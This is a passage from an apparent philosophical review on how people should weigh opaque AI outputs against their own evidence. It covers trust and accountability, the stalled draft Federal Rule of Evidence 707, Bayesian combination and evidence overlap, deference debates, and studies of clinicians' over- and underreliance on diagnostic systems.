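Koskinen and Peters disagree about whether scientists can build on one another's work when part of it comes from an opaque system. Koskinen starts from the view that scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they cannot check. This trust is more than the reliance they place on a thermometer, because a colleague who fakes data has betrayed them and not merely disappointed them. Scientists can use instruments they don't understand because someone else understands them and can take responsibility for how they work, including any value judgements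 built into them, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one case. Koskinen thinks nobody can do this for a classifier that is opaque even to its makers. She grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but thinks their tests support only reliance.

Peters replies that human classifiers are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan might point to amyloid plaques in one region of the brain, describe her training, and add that her previous diagnoses have been highly accurate. Her colleagues would normally accept this, although irrelevant features of the scan may have influenced her without her noticing. If trust required a full account of what led to her diagnosis, nobody could trust any scientist. Koskinen, in a response that Peters quotes, asks only that someone be able to describe the basis of the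 classifications on request and explain the criteria for individual ones.

Peters does not claim that a good record is enough to meet this demand. For scientists to trust the developers of an opaque system, the developers must ensure that it is accurate, validated by AI experts, designed with scientists' help, and monitored and constrained in its performance. They must also explain its outputs in a way that is understandable, consistent and sufficiently faithful to how it works. A trained system has obvious counterparts to the neuroradiologist's training and past accuracy, but not to the plaques, which are a reason that a colleague can examine on the scan. Peters relies on explanation methods to supply something similar, so the reply to Koskinen is only as good as those methods.

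Smart and colleagues also ask who can answer for an output, but mainly as a moral question. Despite their title, they accept that reliability can justify belief. They deny that it can morally justify decisions with serious consequences for people, such as how long someone stays in prison, because those affected must be able to contest the decision and hold somebody accountable. One of their complaints also bears on belief. A prisoner cannot give a risk-scoring model new information that might lower his score. If the judge has such information, she can no longer treat him as a typical member of the group that the model's track record is based on.

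### The question in court

American federal courts face this problem in practice when a party offers an output as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when a technician who knows nothing about the system presents its output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces, applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted simple scientific instruments.

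Rule 707 is not in force, and in late 2026 its future is doubtful. After mixed public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the text in May 2026 but decided to study it further instead of publishing it again. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June, the committee above the Advisory Committee took no action and sent the proposal back, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

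Under the revised draft, the party offering an output would have to show that, more likely than not, the output will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The party would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that found a low rate of error.

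The draft's explanatory note also says that when nobody can explain a system's results, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may make up for the missing explanation by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would also have courts ask whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system.

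The reference-class problem also arises here. According to the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in "circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". The note does not specify how similar is sufficient. If a face-recognition system is 95 per cent accurate overall but 60 per cent accurate for people of the defendant's age, one side can truthfully cite an error rate of 5 per cent. The other side can reply that the relevant rate is 40 per cent, but only if someone has tested the system on enough people of that age.

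## How should an output be combined with the user's own evidence?

Even the right error rate, such as one for people of the defendant's age, settles how much weight an output deserves only when the user has no other evidence. Users usually do have other evidence. The doctor has listened to her patient's chest and looked at the film before she sees the score, and she has to decide what to believe in light of all of it. Grote and colleagues point out that this resembles older philosophical problems about testimony and about disagreement between equally well-placed people. But part of the problem is arithmetic, which shows why opacity matters here.

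### A rule for combining evidence

Suppose the doctor has made a finding F, and the system has then returned an output O. Among patients with pneumonia (D), the proportion who have both is p(F | D) · p(O | F, D), which is the proportion with the finding times the proportion of those who also get the output. The same holds for patients without pneumonia. Dividing the first product by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the two pieces of evidence together, so

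posterior odds = prior odds × [p(F | D) / p(F | not D)] × [p(O | F, D) / p(O | F, not D)]

The first ratio measures the strength of her finding. The last measures the strength of the output among patients who have that finding, which can differ greatly from its strength among patients in general. Test reports usually give only the general figure. If a system returns "pneumonia" for 90 per cent of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and "no pneumonia" for 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity), a positive output has a general ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Whether the doctor can use 9 in the rule depends on how far the system has responded to the same things she has, which she can't see if the system is opaque.

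### One finding, one output, three answers

Suppose 10 per cent of patients like hers have pneumonia, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Her finding has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. The system then returns a positive output.

If the finding and the output are independent given the patient's disease status, she can use the general ratio of 9. The odds become 36 to 9, or 4 to 1, and the probability is 0.80. This would be roughly right if her finding were crackles heard through a stethoscope, because the system's only input is the film. It would not be exactly right, because severe cases of pneumonia tend to produce both loud crackles and dense shadows, so even among people who are ill, those with one are more likely to have the other.

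The finding may instead screen off the output, meaning that once the doctor knows the finding, the output no longer changes the probability of pneumonia. The last ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.31. For example, if her finding is a faint shadow and the system returns a positive output whenever a film shows any shadow, she can predict the output once she has seen the shadow.

It may seem odd that an output with a ratio of 9 adds nothing to a finding with a ratio of 4. It would in fact be impossible if the only possible findings were "shadow" and "no shadow", because an output that depends entirely on the finding can't be stronger evidence than the strongest finding it might rest on. The doctor's finding has to be one value on a graded scale whose higher values have larger ratios, as in this table:

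| Shadow | Per 100 patients with pneumonia | Per 100 without | Ratio | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 58 | 2 | 29 | Positive |
| Faint | 32 | 8 | 4 | Positive |
| None | 10 | 90 | 0.11 | Negative |

The system gives a positive output for 90 of the patients with pneumonia and 10 of those without it, so its general ratio is 9. Someone who knows only that the output was positive should think the shadow may well be dense, but the doctor can see that it is faint.

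The output can also screen off the finding. Suppose her finding is a quick impression that the film shows a shadow, and the system detects whatever she detects, but more reliably. She has this impression for 70 of every 100 films with a positive output and 10 of every 100 with a negative one, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Taken alone, the impression has a likelihood ratio of 4, because she has it for 64 in 100 patients with pneumonia and 16 in 100 without. But once she knows the output, her impression adds nothing. After a positive output, the odds are 1 to 9 multiplied by 9, and the probability of pneumonia is 0.50.

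So the same two ratios can give a probability of 0.80, 0.31 or 0.50. A doctor who starts antibiotics at a probability of 0.6 should treat this patient only if her finding and the output are independent or nearly independent.

The combined probability depends on how many of the system's false positives occur in patients with crackles. Suppose that 160 of every 1,000 patients without pneumonia have crackles, that the system gives 100 of the 1,000 a false positive, and that it detects 90 per cent of pneumonias whether or not the patient has crackles. If only 8 of the false positives are among the 160 patients with crackles, a doctor who hears crackles and receives a positive output should put the probability of pneumonia at 0.89. If 80 are among them, perhaps because old lung scars cause both crackles and shadows, she should put it at 0.44.

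A hospital could find the right ratio by measuring how the system has performed for past patients with crackles. But the doctor has many findings, and few past patients will have had the same combination of them, so she faces the reference-class problem again.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which independence matters even more. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and a system each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5 per cent. After two independent flags, it is 83.1 per cent. If the system had only summarised the film the doctor had already read, its flag would leave the probability close to 6.5 per cent.

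Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the system's cues (individual pieces of information) that the person already has. Suppose all cues are equally informative, a doctor has 4, and the system reports an estimate based on the average of 10, including 2 of hers. The overlap is then 0.2. If she treats the two estimates as independent, she will be as confident as if she had 14 different cues, although there are only 12. By Amin and colleagues' formula, the best combination of the two estimates is as informative as about 11.1 cues. It falls short of 12 because the system reports only an average, and she can't remove the two shared cues from it. She also needs to know the overlap to find this combination.

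Better systems won't necessarily reduce the overlap. In the same model, a system that draws more cues at random from the same pool keeps roughly the same overlap with a given person. If the overlap is large and the person ignores it, her judgment alone is best while the system is weak, the system's output alone is best once it is strong, and deciding with the system's help is never best.

Averaging would prevent some of this overconfidence. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests that a clinician and an algorithm might combine their views by adding their probabilities for each possible diagnosis and rescaling the totals. In the pneumonia example, her own 0.31 and the 0.50 that the output supports would average about 0.40. But an average lies between the two numbers, so it cannot reach the 0.80 that two independent signs of pneumonia warrant.

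Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a cautious user who doesn't know how accurate the system is and wants to be sure of doing no worse, on average, than she would alone. She knows how accurate her own estimates are and can compare them with the system's on many questions, but she seldom learns the right answers. A good strategy is to find the part of the system's estimate that she could not have predicted from her own, and to move her estimate a small way in that direction. If the system tends to err low when she errs high, and she is sure that its estimates follow the truth at least to some extent, a small enough step always helps. If their errors tend to go the same way, the step is safe only if the system is accurate enough, and her own estimates noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share.

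Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On questions about future events, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could have foreseen produces much the same error in both. On the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 for future events and −0.34 for the survey experiments. No other prompt produced a negative correlation. Even with this prompt, combining the human and model forecasts of the survey experiments reduced the squared error by only about 6 per cent compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

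### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's work on authority, defends preemptionism, the view that a human authority's verdict should replace your own reasons on the matter. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the track-record argument for this view. If an authority is reliably better than you at finding the truth, you will be right most often if you believe what the authority believes, because weighing your own reasons as well can only move you away from the authority's verdict.

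Suppose the doctor and the system each give yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients. The system is right 90 times, she is right 80 times, and they disagree about 20 patients. The system must then be right about 15 of those 20, and she about 5. If she always follows the system, she will be right 90 times. If she overrides it whenever she feels sure, and her confidence doesn't predict which disagreements she is right about, she will do worse. But suppose she overrides it for only 4 patients, about whom she knows something it could not have taken into account, and she is right about 3 of them. She will then be right 92 times. The track-record argument for always following the system therefore works only if she cannot pick out such patients.

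Preemptionism gives the right answer when the output screens off her finding. She should then ignore her impression of the film and put the probability at 0.50. The same policy gives 0.50 in the other two cases, but she should put the probability at 0.80 given the crackles and 0.31 given the faint shadow.

The main rival is the total evidence view, which Christoph Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy have defended in various forms. On this view, an authority's verdict deserves a great deal of weight, but people should add it to their own reasons and weigh everything together. This agrees with the combination rule in all these cases, since the rule includes all the evidence and the last ratio determines how much the output adds. But the view does not supply that ratio. A doctor who weighs everything together as if it were independent will arrive at 0.80 every time. A preemptionist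 could therefore say that people who can't tell how much their evidence overlaps with the authority's are safer replacing their own reasons with the verdict. That seems right for someone with little evidence of her own, but much less so for a doctor at the bedside.

### Deferring by default

Lange applies this dispute to AI. Some systems may count as artificial epistemic authorities, meaning that they are substantially better placed than the user to find the truth in some field, and the user recognises this. Lange thinks three standard objections to preemptionism are even stronger for such systems.

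One objection to replacing one's own reasons with a system's output is that authorities can overlook reasons a layperson has. If a system has a record of success, its users may assume that its output already reflects their reasons, and its opacity keeps them from finding out otherwise. Lackey objects that people in a corrupt or irrational community will find it hard to correct themselves if they let its authorities replace their own reasons. A human authority may hesitate or contradict himself, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such warning signs, although a score near 0.5 is arguably one. A third objection is that people who discard their own reasons lose the basis for their beliefs. They can sometimes partly reconstruct a human expert's reasons and rely on those instead, but a doctor who gives up her reasons for an unexplained output has no others to rely on.

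Lange's own proposal is that users should defer to a recognised system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, which Lange calls novel evidence.

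Lange presents this as a total evidence view, on which an output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. But the view differs from preemptionism only when at least one of the four conditions holds, since otherwise the user simply defers. For a doctor with findings of her own, the most important condition will usually be novel evidence.

The doctor can sometimes apply that condition by checking the system's inputs, which don't include crackles if it receives only films. But a system can also respond to a fact that nobody entered. Suppose her patient is too ill to walk, and she takes this as a further sign of pneumonia. If the hospital films such patients on a portable scanner that leaves traces in the image, the system may already have raised the score because of those traces, in which case she would be counting the patient's weakness twice.

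A user can't tell from a list of inputs whether the system used a particular piece of evidence in them. The faint shadow is on the film, but the system may have relied on it or given it no weight. If a language model receives the patient's entire record, its input will include nearly all of the doctor's written findings, but that does not show that they affected its answer.

Lange requires only that the system *plausibly* did not consider the reason. With an opaque system, this is plausible of almost any reason, but it is often just as plausible that the system did consider it. Users will therefore hardly ever defer if they focus on the first possibility, and will almost always defer if they focus on the second.

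Lange suggests giving the system the extra reason, where it allows this, and asking for a new assessment. If the doctor adds "crackles" and the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, she has some evidence that the system had not fully counted them. If the score stays the same, she learns much less, because the system may already have responded to something on the film that goes with crackles, or it may be unable to use them. She should count the crackles separately only in the second case.

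### When strengths become a weakness

Baum and colleagues describe a disagreement that is harder to resolve, because the system may have used the same facts as the person. Herbert, a human-resources manager, is filling an important management post with the help of a system that ranks applicants. He reads the top ten applications himself and puts April among his best three. She has more relevant work experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, has worked abroad, and speaks a foreign language that would be useful but isn't essential. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and he is willing to change his mind. The system recommends three other people and doesn't explain why. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system as reliable, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden faults.

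April is a Black woman, and the system may be biased against her. Or it may have detected that applicants with her particular combination of qualities soon leave for better jobs. In that case, the qualities Herbert likes in her are, in combination, a reason not to hire her. He cannot tell which explanation is correct, so he cannot compare his reasons with the system's. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps April on the list or drops her.

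Herbert can't settle the matter by adding up how strong each reason is, because the reasons interact. Suppose a company has hired 900 people and counts those who are still doing the job well after three years as successes:

| Qualities | Number hired | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 40% |
| Excellent grades only | 200 | 60% |
| Foreign language only | 200 | 60% |
| Both | 100 | 30% |

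Of the people with excellent grades, 50 per cent succeeded, compared with 47 per cent of those without, and the figures are the same for people who do and don't speak the language. Each quality is therefore a slight reason to hire someone. If Herbert multiplies their likelihood ratios as though they were independent, he will give an applicant with both qualities a 52 per cent chance of success, when her real chance is 30 per cent. His estimate is wrong because excellent grades have a likelihood ratio of 1.09 among all the people hired, but only 0.43 among those who speak the language.

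For this reason, Baum and colleagues want explanations to include how the system's reasons affect one another as well as how strong each one is. In a variation on the case, Herbert and the system both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and both treat the bribe as cancelling the degree as a reason to hire April. The system also counts the bribe against her, as a sign of poor character, whereas Herbert, who has few scruples, counts it in her favour, as a sign of useful connections. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe merely cancelled her degree, which he accepts, or also counted against her, which he doesn't.

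Baum and colleagues accept that the user can sometimes solve the problem by comparing how often he and the system have been right in the past. But their records may be equally good or equally bad, and in hiring a record can be hard to establish because a company rarely finds out how well the people it rejected would have done.

Even so, "arbitrary" seems too strong, because Herbert can still base his decision on his best estimate of whether the system is biased. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that it is biased and would have excluded April whatever her merits. If it isn't biased, it excludes 90 per cent of applicants like her who would do badly and 10 per cent of those who would do well. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability of exclusion is 0.55 if she would do well and 0.95 if she would do badly, a ratio of 0.58. If he was two-thirds confident that she would do well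 before, he should now be about 54 per cent confident. The even chance is a guess, and an explanation might give him a better estimate.

An output that agrees with the user's own view can still change her decision by making her more confident. A positive output that raises the doctor's probability from 0.31 to 0.80 agrees with her suspicion, and it may lead her to start treatment when she would otherwise have ordered another test. Baum and colleagues also argue that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it agrees with what the person would have chosen anyway, which overlooks this effect.

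### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three policies for a clinician who disagrees with a system: defer to it, overrule it, or ask another clinician.

In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about a possible skin cancer when both are about equally confident. They thought it would seem reasonable for her to defer to the system, because its developers had probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. On this argument, the output resembles a panel's verdict, but that verdict is based only on a photograph, whereas the dermatologist may have examined the patient.

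Official guidance tends to favour giving users the power to overrule a system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the outputs. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidance seldom specifies when a clinician should use that power. It therefore gives her little help in deciding what to believe.

In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement": if a system contradicts a physician's diagnosis, another physician must give a second opinion. Physicians seem to like this idea. In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, a survey of about 160 physicians, roughly two-thirds would ask for a third opinion even if the AI were more accurate than the physician, and only 11 per cent would follow the AI.

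A second physician is useful mainly because she and the first can exchange reasons. Her verdict alone may be weaker evidence than it seems. If she reads the same film and had the same training as the first physician, she is likely to make the same mistakes, and the combination rule applies to her opinion as it does to the system's. Pozzi and colleagues add that some conditions can't wait for a second opinion. They also object to seeking one only when the physician and the system disagree, since the two can agree and both be wrong. If a fold in the patient's gown misled both, their agreement is no better evidence than either verdict alone.

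Pozzi and colleagues think that no single policy suits every disagreement. In their main example, a 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced clinician, Dr Parker, would give no drug and watch the patient closely. They may disagree because they have different evidence. Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. In that case, she might settle on a short course of the drug, which neither had suggested at first. But Dr Parker could also accept every probability behind PE-TER's recommendation and still disagree with it, because she might think a major bleed is worse, relative to an untreated clot, than the recommendation implies. No rule for combining evidence can settle how much worse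 one outcome is than the other.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, likewise stresses that a treatment decision depends partly on what matters to the patient, so even a perfectly accurate output cannot determine it alone. Holm contrasts the Validation View, that rigorous testing is enough to justify using an output, with the Explanation View, that the clinician also needs an explanation of the output, and defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together. If a system recommends removing both of a cancer patient's breasts, for instance, she will want to know why this is more likely to succeed than the alternatives.

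Holm grants that validation can give the clinician good reason to think the system is right. To that extent, the argument is more about what the clinician owes the patient than about what she may believe. But Holm also notes that the clinician is responsible for combining the output with what else is known about the patient. An explanation could help with this if it showed how much of that information the output already reflects, though whether current methods can show this is a separate question.

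### Testing whether experts know something extra

Researchers can study overlap without looking inside a system. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test of whether experts use information that no algorithm could extract from the available inputs. If they don't, the inputs screen off the experts' judgements from the outcome. Doctors may still make different decisions about two patients with the same inputs, but the difference will be unrelated to which patient turns out to need treatment.

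The researchers match patients whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible, and then swap the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. They do this many times and count the errors after each round. If the doctors know nothing beyond those inputs, the swaps should reduce the number of errors about as often as they increase it. If the swaps nearly always increase it, the doctors must have been telling apart patients who look the same to an algorithm.

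Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score uses nine characteristics, including pulse and blood pressure. Doctors admitted 86 per cent of the patients to hospital, and 55 per cent of their decisions were right in hindsight. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60 per cent of cases. It would have caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent, so the score arguably performed better overall.

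Yet the doctors did have extra information. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home. They might have asked, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score does not include. A less accurate judge can thus have evidence that a more accurate one lacks, and anyone who argues for preemption from track records alone has to address this possibility.

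The test shows whether experts as a group add information, but not for which patients. It also needs pairs with nearly identical inputs, which researchers are unlikely to find among X-rays. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore group patients whom no algorithm of a chosen kind can usefully tell apart, and ask whether experts can. They compared eight leading models with three radiologists at detecting collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists and the models performed about equally well overall. But all eight models returned a positive result for 148 of the X-rays, and the radiologists correctly identified some of these patients as negative. One radiologist recognised 42.9 per cent of the negatives in this group while still detecting 84.0 per cent of the positives.

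These figures give the ratio that the combination rule requires when the output is taken first and the person's judgement second. When all eight models return a positive result and this radiologist disagrees, her verdict has a ratio of 0.16 / 0.429, or about 0.37, so the odds should fall by nearly two-thirds. The estimate is rough, since the percentages imply only 42 negative patients in the group. The comparison may also favour radiologists, because the correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, and radiologists could share mistakes that the models don't make.

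The radiologists in this study had only the film, so what they added came from reading it differently, and a better model might learn to do the same. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore asks whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm feasible in a given setting, regardless of how people and algorithms score on average. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a related check for private information, which compares the best results achievable from the model's inputs alone with the best achievable from the inputs and the human decisions together.

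Researchers can also measure how much useful information a set of judgements contains. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on detecting deepfake videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the total value that information could add to the decisions, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15 per cent. The AI and the people seemed to rely on different features of the videos, so people might have been able to add useful information to the AI's predictions. But when people could see those predictions, their decisions contained only about 30 per cent of the total value, less than half of what they would have got by copying the AI.

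## What do people do when they combine outputs with their own judgement?

The participants in the deepfake experiment would have done better if they had copied the AI's answers, and they are not unusual. Clinicians know much more about their task, but they also find it hard to judge when an output should change their minds.

### Clinicians with current systems

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists while their large academic health system introduced a program that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. If the result is positive, the program moves the scan to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious region. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the negative results and 84 per cent of the positive ones. They rejected 30 per cent of the positives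 in the first year and 12 per cent in the second.

The radiologists may have learned that the flagged clots were usually real, or they may have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who was right. Different behaviour can also produce the same rate. Radiologists who moved their cursor over only 8 per cent of the alerts agreed with 81 per cent of the positive results, and so did those who moved it over 45 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the alerts and the second was checking them. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, but a small change in diagnostic accuracy might not affect those rates.

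*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient, whose correct diagnosis the researchers knew. The results suggest that the value of such help depends partly on how it fits into physicians' reasoning during a consultation, but physicians also showed signs of relying on it too much. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature. It helped physicians correct their initial errors and consider more diagnoses, but created a risk of automation bias.

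*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, that found almost no benefit. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Their median scores were 76 and 74 per cent respectively, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so a physician who handed in its answers unchanged would probably have beaten most of those who consulted it. Advice might be more useful if it came before physicians had settled on a diagnosis, as it could in the simulated consultations.

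### The radiology experiment

A radiologist may fail to benefit from a system's prediction because she knows nothing the system doesn't, or because she combines the prediction badly with what she knows. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations.

In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from a pool of 324. CheXpert, a system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, made predictions from the X-ray alone. Radiologists saw the X-ray either alone, with CheXpert's prediction, with the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

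With these four conditions, Agarwal and colleagues could measure the effects of the prediction and the history separately. CheXpert never sees the history, so any improvement from the history means that radiologists can use information the system lacks.

The researchers also wanted to compare the same radiologist's readings of the same film with and without the prediction, but she might remember her first answer, so they ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists read films from different patients in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read films from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same film. In the third, 35 radiologists read films from 50 patients without the prediction and then again with it.

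There is no definitive test for most of these findings, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covers two broad findings, shadows on the lung and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the patient's history, their probabilities moved 4 per cent closer to the experts' verdict on average. Their probabilities moved 18 per cent closer to CheXpert's when they saw its prediction, but on average no closer to the experts' verdict.

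That average combines gains and losses. The prediction improved radiologists' judgements when CheXpert gave a finding a very low probability, and worsened them when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the judgements of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. These losses are hard to explain if the radiologists were combining the evidence correctly, because someone who does that can ignore a prediction that adds no information.

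#### Two mistakes

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula to their answers:

log of final odds = b · log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d · log(odds from her own reading)

The correct rule for combining evidence sets b and d to 1 and uses the prediction's ratio among patients with the findings the radiologist saw. The formula fitted best with b at 0.26, d at 0.88 and the prediction's general ratio, which is correct only if the prediction is independent of the radiologist's reading. So the radiologists gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen on the film.

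The two mistakes sometimes partly cancel out. In the earlier example, the doctor's own finding puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 9, and the system's positive output has a general ratio of 9. With these values of b and d, she would put the probability of pneumonia at about 0.46, however much the output overlaps with her finding. If her finding is crackles, this is far below the correct probability of about 0.80. If it is a faint shadow that the system has detected again, 0.46 is too high, and she should have stayed at 0.31.

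A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of her own evidence can change her mind in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition and the system returns a probability of 0.3. Someone who knows nothing else should raise her probability from 0.1 to 0.3. But a radiologist who has seen a dense shadow might expect the system to return 0.8. The lower number suggests that this shadow is unlike the usual ones, so she should become less confident that the patient has the condition, but she will become more confident if she treats the number as independent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the prediction as independent would shift confidence in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings. In those readings, seeing the prediction moved radiologists further from the experts' verdict.

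Agarwal and colleagues' estimate of the correct ratio assumes that the probabilities a radiologist gave without the prediction reflect everything she noticed on the film. They inferred what she noticed from those probabilities because nobody can observe it. If the probabilities leave something out, the estimate may be wrong. But the finding that predictions in the middle of the range did harm comes directly from the experiment and doesn't depend on this assumption.

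Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case. For shadows on the lung, the best policy assigned most cases either to CheXpert alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. It assigned few cases to a radiologist with the prediction, because seeing it made radiologists no faster and often no more accurate. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would assign many more cases to a radiologist with the prediction.

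CheXpert dates from 2019. A newer system that also used the patient's history would probably draw on more of what the radiologist already knows, so treating its prediction as independent would be a bigger mistake.

### Too much reliance, or too little?

An older experiment seems to show the opposite problem, too much reliance on the output. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

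These results are less contradictory than they look, because Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists gave a prediction, while Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when a suggestion was wrong. Someone who can't tell when a more accurate system is wrong is right to defer to it, but she will then repeat all of its errors. This would count as complete overreliance in many studies, even though she could not have done better.

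Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues against philosophers who hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the system's accuracy does not determine how accurate the decisions are. A more accurate system may not improve the outcome if people ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, and Buijsman cites evidence that they do both.

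Buijsman illustrates underreliance with a study by Schemmer and colleagues. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of a system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their own. Buijsman reports that they kept their first answer in 72 per cent of disagreements, and that accuracy was 55.5 per cent without the system and 53.9 per cent with it. Reluctance to switch can't fully explain the lack of improvement, because switching in a random 28 per cent of disagreements would have raised accuracy by about 8.5 points. Either participants tended to switch in the wrong cases, or the two accuracy figures describe different groups of people.

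As evidence of overreliance, Buijsman cites Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters who used a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, which suggests the better system made them less careful.

Buijsman asks whether people ought to use opaque systems, and does not claim that justified belief requires an explanation. Evidence about how people combine outputs with their own judgement still matters for belief, especially for a reliabilist. If a doctor sometimes follows the system and sometimes overrules it, those choices are part of the process that produces her beliefs, so a hospital can't test that process by testing the system alone.

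### When people and systems do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most comprehensive evidence. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the system alone and the two together. It expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations to allow comparison between tasks with different scoring.

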